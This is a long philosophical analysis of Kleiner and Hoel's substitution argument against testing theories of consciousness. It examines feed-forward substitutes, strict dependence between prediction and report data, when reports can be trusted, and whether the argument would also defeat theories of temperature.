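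A substitute for a whole brain is also far out of reach. Doerig and colleagues accept that probably nobody will ever observe an unfolded cortex. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unrolling a network the size of the human brain could take "supra-astronomical" resources, even for a few hundred milliseconds of activity. It also argues that an unrolled network is equivalent to its original only if both start from the same conditions and nobody intervenes on them, since the two tend to diverge after an intervention. Doerig and colleagues treat stimulation of the brain as one more input, which a substitute could be built to handle. This reply is coherent, but it requires the substitute to reproduce the effects of every intervention the experimenter might try, and each one makes the substitute larger.

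A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine whose description is written on its tape. Ganesh substitutes a universal machine for the original machine. Given the original machine's description and input, the universal machine halts with the same output. This output is the inference data, and the prediction data are the sequence of internal states that leads to it. That sequence differs between the two machines and is usually longer in the universal one.

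Such a replacement preserves the final answer but not how long it takes. Hoel regards the exact timing of reports as irrelevant to testing a theory of consciousness. But many psychologists measure reaction times, and if these are part of the inference data, the substitute needs hardware fast enough to match them. The replacement is routine for small programs, since ordinary computers often emulate one another. To replace a person, someone would have to know a program that gives that person's responses. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the unfolding argument that uses a robot controlled by a computer simulation of a real brain. This version needs no separate program for the person's behaviour, but it needs a sufficiently accurate simulation, which nobody has.

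Kleiner and Hoel argue that anyone who thinks a fast enough Turing machine could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, has to accept that substitutions exist. This is right if the experiment is a conversation and P includes such machines. But an experimenter who compares the machine with the person it replaces may want it to answer as that person would, which is harder than passing for human.

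A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states by a fixed rule, based on the states of their neighbours. Some automata with very simple rules can perform any computation that a Turing machine can, so they can produce the same outputs as the system they replace. They have no central processor or separate memory, which makes them internally very different from both computers and brains. Someone would have to translate the input into a pattern of cells and the final pattern back into a report. As with Turing machines, small examples are easy to build, but one that matched a person is possible only in principle.

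The last example is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Kleiner and Hoel call it a prime candidate for a universal substitution and note that, unlike a Turing machine, it has an explicit and relatively simple description of how it would produce its behaviour.

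AIXI is the weakest of Kleiner and Hoel's examples. It can only be approximated, because running it exactly would mean taking account of infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell which of them ever produce a result. Optimal behaviour also doesn't reproduce a person's reports. People miss masked words and press the wrong key, and AIXI would imitate this only if its reward depended on doing so. Kleiner and Hoel describe their examples as "real and viable classes of systems" in everyday scientific use. That is fair for neural networks and computers, but in AIXI's case it fits at most the methods derived from it. Hoel later listed AIXI among the "more exotic" options.

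Kleiner and Hoel set aside a simpler substitute, a look-up table that lists the right output for every possible input, as less reasonable. Usher and colleagues describe the best-known version, Ned Block's "Blockhead", a robot that answers questions by looking them up in an enormous list. The table preserves the outputs exactly with almost no internal processing, but it would be prohibitively large. Covering every sequence of 300 yes-or-no inputs would take 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

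Supporters of IIT accept both feed-forward networks and computers as possible substitutes. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, digital computers may in principle be able to emulate anything that conscious humans do. Whether humans have well-defined substitutes is less settled. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel asks whether a person has a clearly definable input-output function, and lists several things that might rule out a substitute, including quantum processes in the brain. He then assumes that substitutes for humans are well defined, but his doubts matter for the theorem because it covers only systems that could in principle have taken part in the experiment.

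### Refuted by a possible system

A system nobody has built could refute a theory such as IIT, because the theory is meant as a law that covers any physical system, including ones that nobody has made. By contrast, the claim that all swans are white concerns only the swans that exist, so a merely possible black swan doesn't refute it. For a small feed-forward network, we can also work out on paper both what it would report and what the theory implies about its experience. If the two conflict, building and running the network would add nothing.

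Despite the theorem, researchers can still test a theory on people and find that it fails, or that it agrees with every report they collect. But Kleiner and Hoel stress that under independence, whenever a test produces agreement, there is another system that would have produced a mismatch if tested instead. The agreement therefore depends on which systems the researchers happened to choose.

The theorem also doesn't show which system's experience the theory or the experimenter has got wrong. Suppose a recurrent robot and its feed-forward copy both report seeing the word, and IIT implies that only the recurrent one is conscious. Prediction and report then disagree only for the copy. Perhaps the copy does see the word and IIT is false, or perhaps it sees nothing and the experimenter was wrong to trust its report. Or perhaps neither robot sees anything. IIT would then be right about the copy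 but wrong about the recurrent robot, even though prediction and report agree in its case.

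## Why might a theory that follows the reports be untestable?

The mismatches on the first horn arise because a system's internal workings can change while its reports stay the same. A theorist could prevent them by tying the predictions to the reports. If a theory held that whoever says "yes" saw the word, no substitution could refute it, because it would make the same prediction for every system that gave the same report. Kleiner and Hoel anticipate this reply and prove in their second theorem that if the tie is strict, no experiment can test the theory.

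### Actual and conceivable datasets

A theory is not at fault merely because no experiment ever refutes it, since a true theory would have the same record. Kleiner and Hoel therefore need to separate theories that survive because they are right from theories that survive because nothing could have counted against them. They do this with two sets of datasets. The set O contains the datasets that the experiment could produce in the actual world. The larger set Ō contains every conceivable dataset of the same form, including those that would occur only if consciousness were attached to physical systems in some other way than it is. (The capital Ō has no connection with the ō in the earlier proof.)

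Suppose that P contains only human brains, and that in fact everyone who answers "yes" to the masked word shows ignition and everyone who answers "no" does not. O then contains only matching datasets, so the ignition theory never fails. A "yes" without ignition is still conceivable, so it belongs to Ō, and observing one would have refuted the theory.

A theory is *empirically unfalsifiable* if it takes no such risk, which means that there is no mismatch anywhere in Ō. Prediction data and inference data are *strictly dependent* if there is a function f such that

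o_i = f(o_r) for every o in Ō.

Anyone who knows the report can then work out the internal data. Each report goes with only one set of internal data, though several reports may go with the same set. Because the condition covers Ō as well as O, a perfect correlation in the laboratory does not by itself satisfy it. Kleiner and Hoel stress that the dependence holds by assumption and is not a contingent fact about nature. In the simplest case, the prediction data and the inference data are identical, and f changes nothing. In another, the prediction data are always part of the inference data (o_i ⊆ o_r), and f picks out that part.

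### The theorem and a gap in its proof

According to the theorem, if a theory implies that the two kinds of data are strictly dependent, it is either already falsified, meaning that O contains a mismatch, or empirically unfalsifiable.

The proof compares two collections of pairs:

O_exp = { (o_i, o_r) : o ∈ O }

O_all = { (o_i, o′_r) : o ∈ O, o′ ∈ O }

The proof compares two collections of pairs. The first contains the internal data and reports that occur together in one dataset. The second, O_all, combines the internal data of any dataset with the report of any other, and represents what is conceivable. Kleiner and Hoel argue that strict dependence makes the two collections equal. For any pair (d_i, d_r) in O_all, the report comes from some dataset o in O, so d_r = o_r. By strict dependence, d_i = f(d_r) and o_i = f(o_r), so d_i = o_i and the pair already occurs together in o. If the collections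 are equal, every conceivable mismatch is also actual, and the theorem follows.

The step d_i = f(d_r) is the problem, because strict dependence connects the internal data and the report within a single dataset, but a pair in O_all can come from two different datasets. For example, in the masked-word experiment, let f("yes") be ignition and f("no") be its absence.

| Report | Brain activity | In O_exp? | In O_all? | Satisfies o_i = f(o_r)? | Result |
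|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | ignition | yes | yes | yes | match |
| "yes" | none | no | yes | no | **mismatch** |
| "no" | ignition | no | yes | no | **mismatch** |
| "no" | none | yes | yes | yes | match |

O_exp has two pairs and O_all has four, so they are not equal. On these definitions, the ignition theory has no actual mismatches but two conceivable ones, so it is neither already falsified nor empirically unfalsifiable. This contradicts the theorem. The definitions agree only if f is constant, because O_all pairs every report with every kind of internal data, and all those pairs can satisfy o_i = f(o_r) only if there is just one kind.

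The theorem holds if one gives up the free recombination. Definition 4.2 already requires every dataset in Ō to obey the function f. A "yes" without ignition is then not conceivable in the relevant sense, and only the two matching rows remain. In general, the conceivable pairs are

{ (f(o_r), o_r) : o_r is a possible report }.

If every possible report occurs somewhere in O, then each of these pairs does too, because the dataset with the report o_r must have f(o_r) as its internal data. Every conceivable mismatch therefore occurs in O, as the proof requires.

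On this reading there is a mismatch when

inf(o_r) ∉ pred(f(o_r)).

Here inf and pred are applied only to the parts of the dataset that they use. The formula contains the report but no separate brain measurement, so someone who knows the theory, f and the experimenter's rule of inference can work out the verdict for each report without a brain scan. Kleiner and Hoel similarly say that knowing the experiment's design would be enough to evaluate the theory.

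The function f assigns one of the two kinds of brain activity to each of the two reports, so there are four possible functions. Only the one in the table makes both reports match the ignition theory. If f is reversed, both reports contradict the theory, and if f is constant, one of them does. In the theorem's terms, the theory is already falsified in these three cases.

The proviso that every possible report occurs in O also matters. Suppose f assigns ignition to both reports, and the word is so easy to see that every participant says "yes". The theory passes every trial, although a "no" would have refuted it. Only observation can settle whether anyone ever says "no", so even under strict dependence we can learn from an experiment which reports occur, but the brain recordings add nothing.

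### Which theories are caught?

The theorem is stated for a theory that "implies" strict dependence, but "implies" is ambiguous. A theory might imply, as an ordinary prediction, that ignition accompanies every "yes" answer. One "yes" without ignition would refute it, so the theory would be testable. The theorem applies only if the link is built into what the theory counts as its data, so that no observation could contradict it.

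Behaviourism is a clear example, because it bases its predictions on the same behaviour that the experimenter uses to infer the subject's experience. Kleiner and Hoel also include early forms of functionalism that considered only a system's inputs and outputs. Hoel later put Ganesh's functionalist reply in this category too, because its predictions change together with the inferences.

Theories based on access are harder to classify. Block (1995) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness (experience itself) from access consciousness (the availability of information for reasoning and for guiding speech and action). Kleiner and Hoel think that o_i ⊆ o_r holds for any theory in which access determines experience. They say this arguably applies to global workspace theory, attention schema theory and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "fame in the brain".

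In their example, o_r is everything accessible to report, and o_i is the part of it that the theory uses. They conclude that predictions and reports can never conflict. But an experimenter observes only a button press or a sentence, not everything the participant could have said. In the experiment by Ferrante and colleagues, people saw many images that nobody asked them to report. Someone who presses the wrong key also reports something other than what was accessible. If o_r is the actual report and o_i is a brain measurement of what was accessible, neither contains the other, and the data are not strictly dependent.

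Whether the second horn applies to an access theory therefore depends on whether the theory makes a claim about what consciousness is or about how the brain produces access.

In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett makes the first kind of claim. He says that global accessibility *is* consciousness, and warns against treating it as the cause of some further condition. Similarly, a person who is known to everyone needs no further property to be famous. If this is a definition, no experiment could find globally accessible information without consciousness, since the definition leaves nothing more to look for. Hoel cites the passage in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* and concludes that on Dennett's view global workspace theory would be unfalsifiable.

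The neuronal version of the theory also makes the second kind of claim when it says that information becomes accessible through ignition. Data can contradict this whatever consciousness turns out to be. If people reliably reported the masked word and described it correctly without ignition, the theory would be wrong about how access works. The missing prefrontal bursts in the study by Ferrante and colleagues were evidence of this sort. Similarly, Dennett can define consciousness as fame in the brain, or widespread influence, but it takes measurements to find out which contents become influential, and how.

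Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and that people claim to have subjective awareness because they rely on this model. Hoel thinks theories are at high risk of triviality if they explain only why people claim to be conscious, and not why they are conscious. This criticism is fair if the theory adds that being conscious consists in being disposed to make such claims. But the claim about the model can be tested like any ordinary hypothesis. If researchers found the model in the brain and disrupted it, and people went on describing their awareness exactly as before, that would count against the claim.

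Reading these theories as claims about the brain avoids the problem of untestability but may leave them open to falsification by substitution. If experience requires ignition in every system, a computer that gives the same reports without ignition is a substitute. Hoel argues from the existence of shortest programs that theories based on function face the same dilemma.

### Must a trivial theory be false?

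In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel calls a theory trivial if its predictions strictly depend on the experimenter's inferences. This happens when pred and inf are the same function, or are so similar that any possible experiment would yield very little information. For example, inf might be unable to vary unless pred varies too, or both might draw on the same source of data.

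The definition is looser than the theorem's, because it concerns the maps pred and inf, whereas strict dependence concerns the data. Mismatches are possible even with a common source, contrary to what Hoel says, because two people can read the same behaviour differently. In the masked-digit experiment of Del Cul and colleagues, for example, a behaviourist who equates seeing with accurate answers will disagree with an experimenter who relies on the visibility ratings, although both use only behaviour. More trials would not resolve this, because the two disagree about which behaviour indicates experience.

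Hoel then assumes that trivial theories are false, reasoning that otherwise there would be no scientifically informative theory of consciousness. He uses this assumption to argue that look-up tables are not conscious. A look-up table has almost no internal workings, so he argues that a theory could classify it as conscious only because of its outputs. Such a theory would be trivial, and therefore false under his assumption. Hoel says he makes the assumption partly to simplify the wording. Without it, he would describe the table as a system for which no non-trivial theory of consciousness is available. That conclusion is much weaker, since it leaves open whether the table has experiences.

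The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the first horn. If a behaviourist theory always predicts what the experimenter infers, then whenever its prediction about a system is false, the experimenter's inference is false too. So if the look-up table reports an experience but has none, a theory that denies it experience is correct, even though its prediction doesn't match the inference in the formal model. In the blog post *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, Hoel argues that anyone who takes a language model's reports seriously must take the same reports from its substitutes just as seriously. This is a challenge for people who trust such reports, but it gives no independent reason to think that trivial theories are false.

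Illusionists reject the assumption. They hold that there is no private, indescribable experience beyond what the brain does, and that the task is to explain why people believe and say there is. The blog essay *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* defends them with an analogy to imaginary nineteenth-century researchers who study ghosts by comparing their theories with the reports of spirit mediums. One theory predicts a ghost from the cause of death, another from the phase of the moon. A group called the Ghostbusters proposes that there are no ghosts and that psychological mechanisms make the mediums report them. The other researchers rule this out by assumption, because if it were true there would be no informative theory of ghosts.

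The Ghostbusters' theory is nevertheless testable. It predicts when mediums will report a presence and how they will describe it. It also implies that no spirit ever affects matter, so a levitating table with no physical explanation would count against it. Experimenters can test a theory of reports about consciousness in the same way. For example, it might predict that people will answer "yes" to the masked word only if their brains show ignition. Experimenters can compare this prediction with the answers without having to infer an experience. Kleiner and Hoel's theorem does not show that such a theory is untestable, because every prediction in their model is about experiences.

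Hoel replied in a comment under *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* that this is not much of an objection. He wrote that if consciousness is an illusion, his proof does not apply, but then language models are not conscious either. He also called illusionism an extreme position. His reply defends his conclusion about language models but does not show that an uninformative theory must be false.

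A follow-up essay, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, makes this point using computation as an example. If we define a computer as a system whose states map onto the steps of an algorithm, there is no further scientific question about which systems *really* compute. The definition is therefore trivial in Hoel's sense, but nobody concludes from this that computers do not compute.

The ghost analogy is also less persuasive because most people have never seemed to meet a ghost, whereas everyone seems to have experiences. Many philosophers think this gives each of us evidence of experience that does not depend on anyone's reports. Illusionists answer that the brain produces this seeming, and that a good theory of reports would explain it too. Tests can show whether the theory explains the reports, but they cannot establish the illusionist claim that opponents reject, which is that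 there is nothing else to explain.

### Theories close to strict dependence

In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) proposes designing AI systems to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply. His model is the look-up table. He argues that only behaviourist theories could imply that it is conscious, so he examines these theories more closely than before.

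Hoel now holds that if a theory predicts from reports while the experimenter infers from a larger body of behaviour that includes those reports, the data are still strictly dependent. If the two sets of behaviour only partly overlap, a mismatch is possible, but the theory may be so close to strict dependence that it has little testable content. Hoel counts it as a sign of this if the line between prediction data and inference data is arbitrary, if the two could be swapped without weakening the case for the theory, or if they disagree only in trivial ways.

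In binocular rivalry, a theory might predict what a person sees from their eye movements, while the experimenter infers it from button presses. The prediction and the inference could differ if the person pressed the wrong button, so the theory is falsifiable in the strict sense. But one could just as well predict from the button presses and check against the eye movements. Agreement would show that the two kinds of behaviour go together, but would do little to explain why either accompanies experience. Hoel gives no measure of how close to strict dependence is too close, so this is a matter of judgement.

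The 2026 paper also gives evidence that behaviourist theories are false, which the earlier paper had assumed. Hoel points out that consciousness is closely related to brain activity, which these theories ignore. They also have trouble accounting for dreamers, babies and locked-in patients, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Magnetic stimulation of the brain can make people see colours, but he argues that taking control of someone's speech to make them report colours would not. This last comparison is a thought experiment, but the other arguments draw on observation.

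However, if evidence can count against behaviourism, then behaviourism is falsifiable under at least one method of inference. For example, a sleeper might lie still and describe a vivid dream on waking. A theory that uses only behaviour at the time predicts no experience, while an experimenter who also accepts the later description infers that there was one. The prediction data are still part of the inference data, so strict dependence holds, but the prediction and the inference disagree, so the theorem's other outcome applies and the theory is already falsified. A behaviourist could count the later description as relevant behaviour, which would restore the agreement and remove the test.

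## Must a report mean the same in every system that gives it?

The proof of Kleiner and Hoel's theorem for independent data needs an unstated premise, that a report supports the same conclusion whatever system gave it. Given that premise, either the theory is false or every inference from a report is wrong. Nobody who runs experiments on people could accept that every inference is wrong, because it would mean that no participant has ever reported an experience correctly. The theory therefore seems to be false if the premise holds.

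### One failure for each report

In the masked-word example, we assume that all four combinations of report and ignition are possible. If the ignition theory is true, a system sees the word if and only if it shows ignition.

| Report | Brain activity | Inferred experience | Actual experience, if the theory is true | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | ignition | seen | seen | right |
| "yes" | none | seen | not seen | **wrong** |
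| "no" | ignition | not seen | seen | **wrong** |
| "no" | none | not seen | not seen | right |

The inference fails only in the two cases where it disagrees with the prediction. A researcher whose participants all fall in the first or last row would never draw a wrong conclusion.

Kleiner and Hoel reach their stronger conclusion by labelling each inference with its report alone. They write inf(o_r) where the model strictly requires inf(o), and admit that this slightly abuses the notation. The shorthand leaves out which system gave the report. Let e(p) be the experience that a system p actually has. If the theory is true, a universal substitution guarantees that

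for every o_r, there is some p in P(o_r) with inf(o_r) ≠ e(p).

The theorem says something stronger:

for every o_r and every p in P(o_r), inf(o_r) ≠ e(p).

The second statement follows from the first only if an inference that is right for one system in P(o_r) is right for all of them. One could also save the theorem by calling a rule of inference wrong if it fails for even one possible system. But the second option would then be easy to accept, because a rule can fail for some strange machine and still be right about every human participant.

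If we grant the premise, the ignition theory is worse off than the theorem suggests. The theory implies that the "yes" in the first row is correct. By the premise, the "yes" in the second row is then correct too, but the theory implies that it is wrong. The theory is therefore false, and we can no longer conclude instead that every inference is wrong. The same goes for any theory with definite predictions that implies a report is correct in one system and wrong in another. Granting the premise therefore comes close to assuming that internal workings can't affect experience when reports stay the same. Someone who believes they can has no reason to grant it without an argument.

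### Neutral between theories or between systems?

The usual argument for the premise is that rejecting it looks circular, since a supporter of IIT who dismisses a "yes" from a feed-forward copy of a person would be relying on the theory under test. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel tries to prevent this by defining inferences as empirical reasons, independent of any particular theory, to think a system is conscious. He wants experimenters to keep the assumptions behind these inferences as neutral as possible.

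An inference from a report to an experience can depend on which system gives the report without depending on any particular theory of consciousness. Experimenters already interpret the same word differently depending on who says it and what state they are in. They discount a "yes" from someone talking in their sleep, for example, and they don't need IIT or global workspace theory to justify this.

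Usher and colleagues list three conditions for trusting a report: we have no reason to suspect that the speaker is lying or hiding something, the mechanisms that connect experience to speech or movement work reliably, and the system resembles us in relevant ways, such as in brain structure and information processing. Experimenters already rely on this resemblance when they assume a report instead of asking for one. They are confident that an attentive adult sees a clearly visible picture because they would see it themselves, and the participant's brain is much like their own.

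A feed-forward robot lacks this resemblance, at least in its causal structure. Usher and colleagues add that the cerebellum, a part of the human brain with feed-forward-like processing, has no particular role in human consciousness. But theories of consciousness disagree about which resemblances are relevant. An experimenter who trusts only recurrent systems favours IIT and recurrent processing theory from the start. A cruder rule, such as trusting people who are awake and suspending judgement about machines, favours no theory.

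The formal model allows such a rule, since o_r is by definition whatever the experimenter uses to infer the experience. If the experimenter takes into account that the participant is human, then o_r is "yes, from a human" and not just "yes". A substitute has to match all of o_r, so only a human brain can replace a human brain. The proof of a mismatch still works, but the computers and feed-forward networks that made independence plausible no longer qualify as substitutes.

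The experimenter could also use brain data in the inference. In *Brain states matter. A reply to the unfolding argument*, Kleiner (2020) proves that the premises of the unfolding argument would cause the same problem for almost all theories of consciousness. Kleiner then rejects the premise that experimenters cannot use measures of brain activity to test such theories, and shows that the argument fails without it.

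*Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes a measure that could play this part. Researchers send a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the brain's electrical response across the scalp. The response is long-lasting, widespread and varied in people who are awake, and in those dreaming in REM sleep or under ketamine. It is short, local and stereotyped in deep non-REM sleep and under other anaesthetics. The measure can therefore support the inference that one sleeper is dreaming and another is not, even though both are human and lie equally still and silent.

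This measure would be a poor choice for testing IIT, because it detects widespread and varied causal interactions, which are close to what consciousness is according to IIT. Usher and colleagues, following Kleiner, answer that experimenters can use brain markers without endorsing the theory they are testing. That is true if the experimenters first validate the marker against people's reports, but a marker validated this way may mean little in a system without a cortex.

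In *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, Usher (2021) instead disputes that the feed-forward copy behaves like the original. Usher and colleagues later pointed out that a recurrent network's output depends partly on its own state, so the network can remain active without input, as a dreaming brain does. They add that the two networks may respond differently when disturbed.

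If two systems behave differently, the experimenter has grounds for treating their reports differently. This reply doesn't work against the case of a robot controlled by an accurate simulation of a brain. Usher and colleagues accept that this version of the argument is less controversial, and focus on its other premises.

### Trusting only humans

Usher and colleagues propose that researchers should, for now, build and test theories of consciousness on humans. Under their "humility principle", the results do not extend to systems very different from us, so a feed-forward robot's reports would not count for or against a theory.

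Usher and colleagues support this with Ned Block's example of Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek*. Data's functional organisation is like a human's, which is a reason to think he is conscious, but he is built very differently, which is a reason to doubt it. Block argues that we have no rational way to decide whether Data is conscious. Usher and colleagues leave open whether evidence from humans could eventually support conclusions about such systems.

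Kleiner and Hoel reject the restriction. They consider a version in which an experimenter trusts reports because of shared biological make-up, or homology, and object that non-human behaviour would then carry no information about consciousness. If a complex animal acted as though it were in pain and a theory predicted that it felt nothing, researchers would have to accept the theory's prediction. They mention cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, which researchers use to study consciousness. These animals are highly intelligent, but they are only distantly related to us and have very different nervous systems. Kleiner and Hoel also point out that some artificial neural networks develop brain-like features, such as susceptibility to visual illusions and grid cells, which help animals track their location. They ask why biology should matter more than the ability to report or behave intelligently.

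This is a good objection to restricting the science to humans, but Usher and colleagues allow that animals with nervous systems similar to ours may also fall within its scope. Monkeys probably qualify, while octopuses are a hard case.

An octopus protecting an injured arm is also stronger evidence of experience than a substitute's report, because nobody designed the octopus to match human behaviour. The feed-forward copy answers "yes" because someone chose its connections to reproduce a person's answers, and it would do so whether or not the copying preserved the experience. This argument doesn't rely on any theory of consciousness. But it doesn't show that the copy has no experience, and it doesn't apply to a machine that came to report experiences without being modelled on anyone.

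Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that supporters of IIT cannot distrust the copy's reports while trusting people's. They think that causal-structure theories lead to a form of epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effect on behaviour. If a system without experience can give all the reports that a conscious person gives, it is unclear why anyone's reports should be a guide to experience. IIT's axioms about what experience is like rest on such reports, so Herzog and colleagues conclude that accepting the theory means rejecting its axioms.

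This conclusion seems too strong. An actor can recite a witness's testimony word for word without having seen the accident, and this does not discredit the witness, because we judge testimony by how it came about. Human reports could be reliable because the brain processes that produce them are closely connected with those on which experience depends. But an actor will admit to having seen nothing if asked, whereas the copy would insist that it has experiences, just as the person does. A supporter of IIT has to hold that this insistence is good evidence when it comes from the person and worthless when it comes from the copy.

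### Substitutions within one brain

Kleiner and Hoel also argue that restricting the tests to humans probably wouldn't be enough. They think a human brain can probably change internally while its reports stay the same, particularly if experimenters intervene with magnetic stimulation.

No two "yes" trials produce identical brain recordings, so some changes in brain activity leave the report the same. But no known intervention in a human brain completely changes the theory's prediction while leaving every report intact, as a universal substitution would.

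Neither of the two stimulation studies that Kleiner and Hoel cite provides an example. In one, stimulating the prefrontal cortex impaired people's awareness of how well they were seeing, as their own judgements showed. The other used stimulation and brain recordings together to probe the brain in altered states of consciousness.

Allen, Viola and colleagues came closer to the question in *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*. They tested recurrent processing theory's distinction between feed-forward and recurrent activity by stimulating the brain early or late relative to an image. They also used a pulse designed to suppress conscious detection. If the pulse works, people stop reporting the image, so the inference drawn from their reports changes along with the brain activity and there is no substitution.

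Usher and colleagues propose a test that uses stimulation to briefly disrupt recurrent processing in one area of the brain. Researchers would check, from their own experience or from volunteers' reports, whether the experience changes. If it doesn't, this counts against the view that human consciousness requires recurrence. They also suggest strengthening recurrent connections in someone in dreamless sleep to see whether the person begins to dream.

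Kleiner and Hoel need a case in which the brain changes but the reports don't, and the first experiment could produce one. If only human reports count, whether anyone can answer "yes" without ignition is also an experimental question. A theory that failed such a test would be refuted by an observation rather than a mere possibility.

Usher and colleagues anticipate the objection that researchers should replace the recurrent circuits, rather than just disrupt them, with feed-forward ones that produce the same behaviour. The reports would then stay the same by design. Usher and colleagues accept that this is a problem for anyone who wants a general theory of consciousness, but maintain that their test is still valid for humans.

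A thought experiment by Gidon and colleagues, which Usher and colleagues mention, comes closest to a complete substitution within one brain. Someone replays the neural activity that accompanied an experience by forcing every neuron to fire exactly as it did before. The person's responses are also the same. A causal-structure theory may still predict a different experience, because the replay now makes the neurons fire, rather than their effects on one another. The ignition theory's prediction stays the same because ignition is a pattern of activity, which the replay preserves.

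Nobody can control a whole brain this precisely. Even if someone could, an experimenter would have good reason to distrust a "yes" that the equipment forced the person to say, because it would no longer depend on the normal connection between experience and speech. Usher and colleagues make that dependence one of the conditions for trusting a report.

### Liquids that look like water

The essay *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails* compares substitutes with a liquid that merely looks like water. It imagines medieval scientists who cannot agree on what water is and decide to count anything that looks enough like it. Another team then produces pure ethanol, which passes, and the scientists announce that water cannot be made of hydrogen and oxygen. (The essay describes the ethanol as containing no hydrogen. In fact it contains both elements, but it is not H₂O, and the comparison needs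 nothing more.)

Defenders of the H₂O theory have two replies. They can require water to have more than the right appearance, for example the right density and flammability. Or they can say that by "water" they mean the stuff in the Earth's oceans, whatever that turns out to be. The second reply still allows for water on other planets, because they refer to the oceans only to identify the substance the theory is about.

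A theorist can similarly say that "consciousness" means whatever humans have when they see colours and feel pain. A machine that only talks like a human is then not a counterexample to the theory, just as ethanol is not a counterexample to the claim that water is H₂O.

The first reply is less useful here. We can distinguish ethanol from water by trying to light it, but a perfect substitute passes every behavioural test by construction, so extra criteria help only if they concern its internal workings. Chemists can also analyse an unfamiliar liquid without relying on its appearance, but nobody has a comparable test for experience. The comparison explains why a look-alike need not refute a theory, but it doesn't show how to tell which systems are look-alikes.

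In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel accepts that the restriction to humans is conceptually possible and might be justified if the science of consciousness, unlike other sciences, relies on first-person evidence. But he objects that a theory would then escape falsification only through "artificial restrictions", and would be fragile instead of universal. He also points out that anyone who disregards non-human behaviour cannot treat a language model's behaviour as evidence that it is conscious.

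Usher and colleagues could accept this last point, since their humility principle already implies it. The charge of artificiality is fair against a theorist who claims that IIT holds for every physical system but refuses to consider evidence from any system except humans. It is weaker against someone who claims only to explain human consciousness. A restriction to humans also has a rationale that doesn't depend on any one theory, because each researcher knows from their own case that humans can be conscious. But it also means that the theories it protects can no longer gain support from machines.

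Hoel's other objection is harder to answer. He notes that nobody has said what distinguishes an experiment from a substitution, and that some proposed experiments on humans are hard to classify as one or the other. Usher and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers might one day implant structures modelled on other systems into human brains, to test ideas about those systems. The person with the implant would be a human participant and also, in part, a substitute. A rule for trusting reports from humans but not from substitutes does not settle how much weight to give that person's reports.

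## Why does the argument not refute theories of temperature?

The substitution argument needs two measurements of one system, a theory that makes predictions from one measurement, and an experimenter who infers something from the other. Tests in many sciences fit this description. If the argument refuted every theory tested this way, one of its assumptions would probably be wrong. Kleiner and Hoel answer this objection with the example of temperature.

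Suppose a physicist thinks that the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, the energy of their motion. She measures this energy and finds 4.65 kilojoules per mole, so her theory predicts a temperature of about 100 °C. Then she reads a thermometer. A reading of 100 °C agrees with the theory, and a reading of 60 °C counts against it. The energy measurement corresponds to the prediction data and the thermometer reading to the inference data, yet nobody thinks a substitution has already refuted her theory.

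### Where the thermometer reading comes from

Kleiner and Hoel answer that temperature helps to determine the data, whereas experience does not. They draw the physicist's test as

P → O ← T

where P contains the microscopic states of the gas, O the datasets and T the temperatures. One instrument responds to the microscopic state and the thermometer responds to the temperature. A test of a theory of consciousness looks different:

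P → O ⇉ E

The double arrow stands for pred and inf, which lead from the data to an experience. No arrow leads back from E to O, on the assumption that the brain alone determines both the recording and the report. Kleiner and Hoel trace this assumption to the physicalism common in neuroscience and to the privacy of experience, which others can learn about only through reports.

The two diagrams differ only if temperature is part of the physical state and experience is not, so the contrast is less secure than it looks. Mercury rises in a thermometer because molecules strike the glass and pass on some of their energy. If temperature is average kinetic energy, this explanation is complete, and both instruments respond to the microscopic state. T is then part of P, and the arrow from T is also an arrow from P. Similarly, if seeing a word is a state of the brain, an arrow from the brain to the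 answer "yes" may already be an arrow from the experience.

The argument does not refute the physicist's theory for a simpler reason: her two kinds of data are not independent. When she heats the gas, both readings rise, and she cannot change the average energy much while the thermometer stays at 100 °C. The link between them does not hold by assumption either, since we can easily conceive of a thermometer that stayed at 20 °C while the energy doubled. The theorem about strict dependence therefore does not apply.

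Sometimes the two readings do differ. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) discusses the complaint that temperature is not simply mean molecular kinetic energy, although many philosophers have said it is. In a piece of copper at room temperature, for example, the electrons that carry current have on average about a hundred times the kinetic energy of the molecules in the surrounding air, yet a thermometer gives the same reading for the copper and the air. This is in effect a substitution, and it refutes the claim that temperature is the average kinetic energy of the particles in every substance. Physicists kept the concept of temperature and trusted the thermometer, partly because no heat flows between the copper and the air. They adopted a more general definition based on how a system's entropy changes with its energy.

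Physicists could test theories of temperature because a thermometer is separate from the things it measures. Someone could build a box that displays "100 °C" however cold it is, but a physicist could discover the error by holding a thermometer against it. A system being tested for consciousness produces its own reports, and nobody has an outside instrument that could check them. This difference does not depend on whether experience is physical.

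### Defining a state by what it does

The 2026 blog essay *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* objects to the contrast between the diagrams. It imagines a critic who tells the physicist that she has explained only why mercury rises to a certain line, not whether the gas is really at that temperature. The complaint is silly, because "temperature" is just a name for whatever makes mercury expand, burns paper and turns water into steam. People similarly complain that illusionists have explained only why someone *says* "I am seeing red".

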